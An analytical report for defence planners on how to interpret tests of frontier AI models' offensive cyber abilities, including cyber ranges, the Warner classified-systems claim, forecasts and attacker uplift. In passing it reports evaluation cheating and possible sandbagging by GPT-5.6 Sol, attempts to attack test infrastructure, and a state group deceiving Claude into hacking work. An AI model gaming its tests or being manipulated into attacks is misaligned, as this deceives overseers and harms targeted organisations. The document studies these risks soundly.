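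In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attempts account for 96 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps each. That is a little more than halfway, far enough to be useful to a human attacker who could take over.

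AISI's May report covers a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in AISI's earlier report. This version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery such as pumps and valves, so it resembles many military and infrastructure targets more closely than an office network does.

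In April the earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed on the Cooling Tower range after getting stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had hardly been tested on the industrial part. To interpret a failure, planners need to know where the attempt stopped, which a score alone does not show.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone has given it access. This is a lower bound, so the model's true capability may be higher. However, the test ranges have no human defenders or software that detects and blocks intruders, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

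Those omissions could change the result a great deal. Suppose defenders had a one-in-twenty chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps. They would end about four attacks in five before the last step, even if the agent made no mistakes. An agent that knew it was being watched might move more quietly, which would lower the chance at each step. AISI has no measurements for either case. It says it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack hardened networks, because it had not tested one, although Help Net Security reported in April that the model could not reliably do so on its own.

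A range is also easier than a real network because its designers made sure there is a way through. An attacker on a real network may spend days on a route that leads nowhere. But a determined attacker has advantages the test left out, such as human help, better software around the model and a larger budget. AISI found that performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so the tests may understate what the model could do with more tokens.

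### Other ranges and other models

Results from other groups' ranges need the same care. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) used a commercial provider's exercises, which, like many military exercises, begin after a first break-in. It reports that in one exercise, which imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, an agent took 4 hours and 11 minutes to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. That is 85% of those it discovered but only about 55% of the whole network. The time is the better of two sessions, so planners can learn from it what is possible but very little about what is typical.

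That network had ordinary weaknesses: default passwords on its equipment, reused passwords, and a central server that stored passwords in a recoverable form. Success there is evidence of how an agent deals with careless administration, which is common enough to make this a realistic test of many targets. It doesn't measure the model's ability with zero-days.

*AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, is an open benchmark with eight simulated company networks, 156 internal machines and 15 real web applications. It tested six combinations of model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four Chinese models, and recorded the exact version of each. It told the agents that they would get no credit for reaching a machine through the software that runs the simulation. Without such a rule, testers could mistake an attack on their own test equipment for skill at attacking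 networks. Planners also have to consider agents that leave the test environment as a threat in themselves when they revise the threat model.

AISI's most recent published comparison, from July, measured open-weight models and found that they performed better on narrow tasks. On those tasks, one model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but on the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For this model at least, an assessor who had only the narrow-task scores would have overestimated how well it could carry out an attack and placed it about three months too close to the leading models.

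A weakness of all these tests is that they had no active defenders. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and staff who respond in real time. RAND agrees that tests need active defenders but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. Defenders also make the results harder to interpret, because a model that fails against a good team might succeed against a tired one. Testers would have to run more of these expensive attempts to average out the difference.

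### What ten attempts can tell a planner

Even on a cyber range without defenders, ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. One attempt may use 100 million tokens, so ten use up to a billion, and few testers run many more. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty by giving the span of success rates compatible with the result.

For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. Any rate in between is reasonably consistent with AISI's result.

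| Model and range | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (AISI, May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Any model that fails every attempt | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

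The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview mostly overlap. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more successes in either direction could still occur up to 26% of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the later version is better at The Last Ones. AISI had another reason to call the later version stronger, because it was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 scored 2 of 10 in one report and 3 of 10 in another, which is no reason to think the model had changed.

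The last row of the table matters most for planners, because ten failures in ten attempts are far from enough to show that a model cannot do a task. The model could still have a success rate of nearly 31%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in forty. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 2.5% when *p* is about 30.8%. To bring the upper end below 5% by the same method, testers would need 72 failures in a row.

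More attempts would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. A hundred attempts could use as many as ten billion tokens, and thirty successes among them would still give an interval of about 21% to 40%. Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording the steps or milestones the agent reached, as AISI does. Average progress is a less noisy measure than complete success, but the steps in one attempt are not independent, because an agent that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones.

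The width of an interval matters less when an attacker can try again. At the bottom of the April interval, where each attempt has a 7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. With a 30% chance per attempt, that rises to 97%. On an unmonitored network, even the low end of AISI's interval therefore implies a serious threat. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may have only one chance, and the difference between 7% and 65% matters a great deal.

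The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so testers have to restore the range to its original state after each one. Otherwise, traces of an earlier success can make later attempts easier. RAND observed one AI model using progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND also notes that defenders who clean up only partly after an intrusion may leave a faster route for the next agent.

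A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance. It doesn't account for differences between the cyber range and a real network, whether the testers got the best out of the model, or how the next version will perform. Errors from these sources can easily be larger than the statistical one. A planner therefore can't simply copy an interval of "7% to 65%" from tests on the range into a risk estimate for a military headquarters.

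### Authorised tests on live networks

Testing a model on a working network removes many of these differences. The network runs software that people use, its configuration mistakes are real, and its security staff may be trying to catch the intruder. Organisations have long hired or employed "red teams" to attack their working networks, and a red team can use an AI model as one of its tools.

AISI has done this on a small scale. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used frontier models to search the institute's own cloud research platform for configuration mistakes. The NSA has done it on a much larger scale and in greater secrecy. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own environments and was impressed by the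 model's speed and efficiency. The officials did not say which flaws the model found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

Live tests also have limits. Red teams follow rules and usually avoid crashing systems that people depend on, so their tests cannot show what an attacker who didn't care about damage would do. They often begin with an account, a network map or other help that an outsider would have to obtain, which makes the attack look easier than it is. Because people steer the work, it is hard to say how much the model contributed. Testers cannot restore a live network to its original state and repeat the same attack, so a live test usually gives one result from one network on one day. The result is also a list of the organisation's weaknesses, which gives the organisation a strong reason to keep it secret.

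Because the testing is secret, outsiders depend on what officials choose to say about it. Senator Mark Warner made the best-known statement in June.

### "Not in weeks but in hours"

Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, where weeks might have been expected. He attributed the claim to General Rudd, who had told him in a private briefing, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Warner had a reason to choose the most striking version, because he was arguing at the time for mandatory testing of models before release, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* points out.

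The Economist quoted him on 14 June. About a week later the line spread on social media, where many users took it to mean that the model had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied on 21 June that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and regretted leaving out the caveats. He later added that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official's account was that Rudd did talk about hours rather than weeks, but was describing a red team's test of internal networks.

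On 23 June an official, possibly the same one as before, gave the Associated Press a narrower version on condition of anonymity. SecurityWeek quotes the official as saying that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test through Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, but this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also treated the event as a red-team test, not an outside breach.

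Details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Warner had said "our classified systems", meaning the government's, but *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems*, in Tom's Hardware, described them as the NSA's and changed Joshi's "other tools" to "other defensive tools". The article also dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing, which made the test look like the cause of the export restrictions that the government imposed the next day. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards of a different model, Fable 5. An analyst who counted each article as a separate source would have counted Warner's statement several times.

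The accounts agree that US agencies tested Mythos on classified systems, with permission, and that the model or the team using it found flaws quickly. Rudd probably did say "hours". The accounts disagree about whether anyone broke in, which matters most to a planner. As the first section explained, finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and taking control of a network requires more than either. "Broke into almost all of our classified systems" could describe two events that would call for very different responses. In one, a team with administrators' help found one unpatched flaw on each of several networks. In the other, a model took over a string of well-defended networks almost unaided.

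A planner with the right clearance could settle much of this by asking the NSA for the test report and looking for:

- the systems that the team tested, how it chose them, and whether "almost all" means almost all of those or almost all that exist
- where the team started, since classified networks are normally cut off from the internet and the testers may have begun inside with an ordinary user's account, or with more
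- what the team counted as success, from noticing a flaw to copying secret files
- how much of the work people did, and what software they had built around the model
- whether defenders knew about the test, and whether they tried to stop it
- how long the same team would have needed with its usual tools

The public does not know what took weeks in the comparison "hours, not weeks". If an experienced team with ordinary tools had already broken into the same systems in a few days, the model would have saved some time. Tom's Hardware also relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos to the agency's needs. A foreign service that stole the model would not have those engineers.

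The remark may also be better evidence about the networks than about the model. Planners normally count on classified networks being hard to reach, and the computers inside may be old and slow to receive updates. AISI found that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network, so it might do well on a classified one without being any stronger than AISI's tests suggest. In the formula from the first section, this would raise the estimate for vulnerability and leave the estimate of the attacker's capability almost unchanged. It would also mean that an attacker with a weaker model, or a disloyal employee with no model, could do serious damage.

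Suppose that, before Warner's remark, a planner had estimated a 30% chance that Mythos could take control of a defended classified network, starting from inside. If such a remark is twice as likely to become public when the model can do this as when it has only found flaws quickly, the estimate should rise to about 46%. The factor of two is a guess, and it is low because a misunderstanding between a general and a senator can easily turn "found flaws in" into "broke into". The AP's official gives a reason to lower it further, but an official worried about public alarm has a motive to play the result down.

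The test report would deserve far more weight than a general's remark about real networks, and some people in the US government have presumably read it. An assessor in an allied country usually has not. For that assessor, AISI's ten attempts on a simulated network are better evidence than the remark, because their set-up is published and their limits are stated.

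## Estimating what the tests did not reveal

An adversary would not have to work under the conditions of AISI's tests. Planners therefore have to estimate how far the model's true ability exceeds its test score, and allow for the ways a score can be too high. They also have to estimate when an adversary will have an equally capable model.

### Why a success gives only a minimum

A successful test gives a lower bound because a well-resourced adversary could use the testers' set-up and then keep looking for a better one.

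Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's measured ability and the best it can achieve. Testers cannot measure this gap directly because they cannot be sure they have found the best set-up. They can only look for signs that it is large.

The bound holds only if the attacker is about as competent as the testers and the success is genuine. A criminal who types in a single request may be less competent, and some successes are not genuine.

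### What can hide a model's ability

The most obvious limit on the tests is the token budget. When AISI tracks progress over time, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. Those tokens cost about $2 at the prices AISI quotes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run. AISI accepts the cap because it keeps old and new models comparable. But it also finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap most understates the abilities of the newest models, which are the ones planners worry about.

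The software around the model can matter even more. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 missed the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs when given the whole file that contains it. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that the same model succeeded on the same flaw in all three runs, using a workflow that divided the review into chunks. The two companies may have counted success differently, so the comparison is rough. But a planner who had seen only Semgrep's result would have thought this flaw was beyond the model.

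Safeguards left switched on are a third cause, though testers can sometimes get round them easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the institute asked again. That may not work for long on the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship, refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also found Astra much better at hacking, so a tester with an ordinary account could easily rank it below Sol by mistake.

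Later versions of a model can also be stronger, as AISI found with Mythos Preview, and anyone can keep improving an open-weight model after its release.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which testers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and saw it reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. METR reported something close to the opposite of sandbagging, because Sol broke rules to score higher. METR was reassured that this misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch, but said it might become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

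OpenAI's own trap tests show how hard such evidence is to interpret. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left an opening to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to use the opening in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what its developers intend. OpenAI may be right, but a model that had learned to spot traps would produce the same result.

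Assessors can narrow the elicitation gap in several ways:

- They can raise the budget until the score stops improving.
- They can give the same task to teams that build different software.
- They can compare versions with and without safeguards.
- They can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, as METR could because OpenAI gave it access to Sol's unedited reasoning.

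If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was in AISI's range tests, the assessor should treat the measured score as a lower bound and say so in the report.

### When a score is too high

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. The undefended ranges can do this, and so can leaked tasks, which a model may have met in training along with their solutions. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI did not trust the result, so it built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. These are the strongest evidence, since the model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

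Cheating causes the largest distortion in the published record. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. No public model that METR had tested with the same agent software had a higher rate of detected cheating.

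METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
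| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none published |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates are well beyond what the suite can measure.

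Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model does the assigned work within the rules, but it understates ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. An attacker on a real network will find no scoring program to exploit, so breaking into a test's hidden files should not count as completing the task. But the break-in is itself a small piece of hacking, and the skill may carry over to real networks. A separate record of each shortcut and the flaw it used would preserve that information.

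METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in the tests, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had a legal right to review the report, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Arguing from the trend also assumes that no sudden jump has occurred, and AISI had recorded one two months earlier.

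### Extending a measurement with a trend

AISI uses time horizons for hacking tasks too, with a stricter standard of 80% success. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens, succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite and take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve to the strongest models released over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

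AISI's estimate was 8 months in November 2025. By February 2026 the institute had revised it to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and in May the institute said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The revision makes a large difference to a forecast. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Over a year, a 4.7-month doubling time gives 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, and an 8-month doubling time gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. If a model can handle one-hour tasks, its successors a year later would handle tasks of nearly six hours at the faster rate and under three hours at the slower one. After two years the factors are about 34 and 8, so a forecast that far ahead depends mostly on the doubling time the planner chooses.

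To check whether any single model was driving its result, AISI recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks, which is some reassurance that the pace is not specific to one set of tasks.

Other sources of error are harder to check. The longest horizons depend on the six long tasks that Mythos Preview always solved. None of these takes an expert more than 12 hours, so the suite can no longer show where the model starts to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction.

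A model with a horizon 5.9 times longer can work through longer puzzles without help, but planners cannot assume that attackers will break into 5.9 times as many networks. The number of break-ins also depends on defenders, on what attackers want, and on steps that the puzzles leave out.

Assessors can still use a trend to judge how surprising a new model is. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. It found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An assessor who had extended the trend in March would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview to appear around November.

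### When adversaries will have the same ability

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview give defenders time only until someone else has a comparable model. Anthropic executives expect such models to be widely available, including to criminals without special skills, in six to 24 months, according to the Greek outlet LiFO's summary of a Politico report. Counted from the April announcement, that means between October 2026 and April 2028. The executives know how hard the model was to build, but their company's case for restricting it depends on others taking time to catch up. Defence planners also have to prepare for the first capable adversary, which could come much earlier than wide availability.

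AISI measured a shorter lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier American ones. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

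If that lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against using its figure this way, because it measured the lag on models released before the jump. The next test, which AISI ran jointly with its American counterpart CAISI, supports the warning. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such tasks.

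A planner can allow for the jump by adding the two estimates. If open-weight models keep following the old trend 4 to 7 months behind, and Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, an open-weight equivalent would arrive 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full interval for the lead, 3 to 13 months, widens the range to 7 to 20 months, or November 2026 to December 2027. The calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes two sets of tests and assumes a steady pace. It happens to fall within the executives' range.

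A hostile state may also have access to a more capable model than any that has been published. It could steal an American model, use one through a false account, or keep its own best model secret. LiFO reports that US agencies want to understand what these models can do before China and Russia have them, but assessors don't know when that will be.

Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimates that a full attempt on its main range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the first model for the price of one with the second. Repeated attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same step. On this range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

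### The claim that small models can already do it

If small public models could already do what Mythos Preview does, there would be no gap to estimate. The best-known argument that they can comes from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took flaws Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested found the serious FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

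Finding a flaw in a large program means first working out where to look, and Fort did this for the models by giving them the one function that contained the flaw. Fort also told them that the function's data came from the network. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems with permission) points out that the prompt for the harder OpenBSD flaw also told the models which piece of arithmetic to look at. Even with this help, only one model worked out the full problem.

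After a reader objected, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function as fixed by its maintainers, testing each model three times. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, so their detection of the original flaw was very little evidence that they could tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one. Only one model was right in every run on both versions. Fort accepted the objection and argued that it shows why the software that filters a model's reports matters.

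Semgrep's researchers removed the hints and gave five public models the whole file, eight times each, for both the FreeBSD and the OpenBSD flaw. They concluded that no model correctly identified either flaw, although GPT-5.4 came close on FreeBSD in two runs. The models did much better when they narrowed the search to the right function for them.

Fort answered part of this criticism with a further experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple program sent every file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000, to one of OpenAI's smallest models, with no hint about where to look. Hundreds of possible flaws survived the automatic filtering. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several real ones, some of which maintainers confirmed. The model calls for all his experiments cost under $100. He concedes the method would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system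 had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

This is fairly good evidence that an attacker with modest money and some skill can already find real flaws in important software. It does not show that small models can build working exploits. Fort asked them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but they could not run code and nobody tested their answers. He says he has not shown open models finding and weaponising a flaw on their own. Weaponising is the step at which Claude Opus 4.6 almost always failed in Anthropic's tests, and where Epoch AI found the clearest gain from Mythos Preview. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all sell security tools, so they have a commercial interest in what readers conclude.

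Planners could therefore date the two capabilities separately. It is safest to assume that capable adversaries already have models good enough to find flaws, but the estimates of several months to two years still apply to turning flaws into working exploits.

### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

Developers face the same uncertainty about their own models, and OpenAI has responded by classifying models before it finishes testing them. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous abilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI writes that it "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model labelled High, as having that level of ability, which is a weaker claim than saying the model met the definition.

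A model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal results on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

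An ordinary rule treats a model as dangerous only once tests show that it is, while a precautionary rule treats it as dangerous until tests give good reason to think it is not. The precautionary rule is better suited to results that set only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because failing a test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Apart from the benchmarks, its main evidence was a set of expert-led tests against a browser and an operating system, both well protected, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws and built complete attacks on both. OpenAI made its own judgement about whether two targets count as "many" systems under the definition. Even so, these results match the definition much more closely than any puzzle score would.

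The rule slows development and uses more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and many research tasks that stopped until engineers could move them to safer systems. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Some of these effects would have occurred anyway, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

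The restrictions also burden defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI expected its filters to interrupt some legitimate users, including people whose work had nothing to do with security. If Astra had turned out to be no better than Sol, these measures would have brought very little benefit, and some flaws that defenders could have found with Astra would have stayed unfixed longer.

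In an invented example, the precautions cost $100 million, including the harm from slower defence, and releasing a truly Critical model without them would cause $4 billion of damage on average. If the precautions prevent all of that damage, they are worth taking whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2.5%. A planner should not read "cannot rule out" as an estimate, because it could describe a chance of 3% or of 60%. A useful follow-up is to ask the developer which tests it had completed by then, and which results would have led it to lower the classification.

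## Judging how much the model upgrades an individual attacker

Officials and security specialists often describe the effect of Mythos Preview by comparing kinds of people. At a Washington conference on 14 May, Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik said that such models give anyone with an internet connection "nation-state capable tools with no training", according to MeriTalk. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, told NBC News that "wannabes" who could not have run these operations a year earlier now hold some of the most powerful tools ever made; SOFX's *Anthropic Mythos Problem, Simply Explained* (2026) repeats the remark. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, Jackson Reed, who founded an AI start-up, predicts that criminal groups will "look a lot more like state actors". "Now you can have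 1,000 Evan Peñas constantly coming at you," said Evan Peña, a founder of Armadin, which uses AI to break into its customers' systems and find flaws, in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Rosiek, Kaiser and Reed describe promotion, in which a model moves an attacker up to a more dangerous class. Peña describes copying, in which the attacker is no more skilled than before but can work in many places at once. Planners need to distinguish the two because promotion mostly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while copying raises the number of attempts, and these are separate terms in the risk formula.

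All four speakers know how attacks work and work for companies that sell protection against them. Their comparisons are useful as claims to test, and such tests usually start with a scale that ranks attackers.

### Attacker tiers

Attacker tiers rank attackers by skill, money and organisation. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, set out six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known flaws, and those in Tier I depend on tools other people wrote. Attackers in Tiers III and IV can find new flaws, and those in Tier IV are well-funded professionals who work in teams for a criminal organisation or a state. Attackers in Tiers V and VI can create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product during manufacture. Creating flaws may take years and billions of dollars. A Tier VI state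 also combines hacking with the rest of its military and intelligence power.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks operations instead of attackers, because a strong state runs cheap operations as well as expensive ones. It calls its five levels "operational capacity", or OC.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
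| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 | About a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Both scales assume that attackers with more skill also have more money and staff, which was reasonable when finding a zero-day took an experienced specialist. A beginner who finds one with Mythos Preview has an ability that the Defense Science Board placed at Tier III, but not the experience, money or colleagues that went with it. Nothing in the model's published results suggests that this person could plant a flaw in a factory's products or time a break-in to coincide with a missile strike. An assessor who moves the beginner up to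 Tier III because of this one skill will overrate the beginner's other abilities.

RAND's scale works better because its budgets can be compared with the price of running a model. An attempt at AISI's main cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, well within RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur. The OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000, which may exceed RAND's budget for a lone professional but is small for a syndicate. The amount of skilled work a given budget buys has therefore changed since RAND published its levels.

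### Comparing with what the attacker could do anyway

Placing an attacker on a scale does not show how much of their ability comes from the model. For that an assessor needs to calculate the uplift:

Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

An assessor can also state uplift as time or money saved, or as the number of extra targets an attacker can handle. Whatever the unit, the hardest part is estimating what the attacker could do without the model, because attackers can already use free hacking tools, rent ransomware from the people who write it, buy stolen passwords and run older AI models.

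*The Myths of Mythos*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), applies this reasoning to three classes of attacker. The leading cyber powers, including Russia, China and the United States, have had comparable abilities for some time, though at greater cost. Advanced criminals, most of them Russian-speaking, can probably match some of those abilities, and AI mainly lets them operate at lower cost and larger scale. The last class is everyone else, including countries without dedicated hacking units. CEPA argues that established attackers already succeeded so often that Mythos "may not make things much worse". If so, the model helps the strongest attackers least. But the argument depends on what counts as success, because a service that always gets into the networks it targets may be able to target many more if each one costs less.

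The best alternative also improves over time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes an April 2026 paper in which researchers built software to coordinate several agents running on a mid-tier open-weight model. They found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Google confirmed two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment that contains the damage from a malicious web page. SANS concludes that the result came mostly from the software and that Mythos "mostly makes it easier and more accessible".

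This result lowers the uplift from Mythos Preview, but it doesn't mean defenders are safer. Suppose a criminal group has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain defence contractor with traditional tools, 15% with an open-weight model and good software, and 25% with a model like Mythos Preview. The uplift is 20 points over traditional tools and 10 points over the best alternative. If open-weight models catch up within a year, the uplift over the best alternative falls to zero, but the group still has a 25% chance of breaking in. A planner can use the 10-point uplift to decide whether to restrict one model, but needs the full 25% to decide how well to protect the contractor.

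### Attacks that used ordinary models

Two reported attacks are the best evidence of uplift in practice, although both involved models weaker than Mythos Preview.

The first is the Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and built software that split the attack into small, harmless-looking jobs. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. Claude agents then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them.

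Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get so much more out of these models than legitimate researchers do. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let anyone else check the account or look for the same group. Anthropic also did not explain how it had measured the work, and counting commands, hours or decisions could produce very different percentages.

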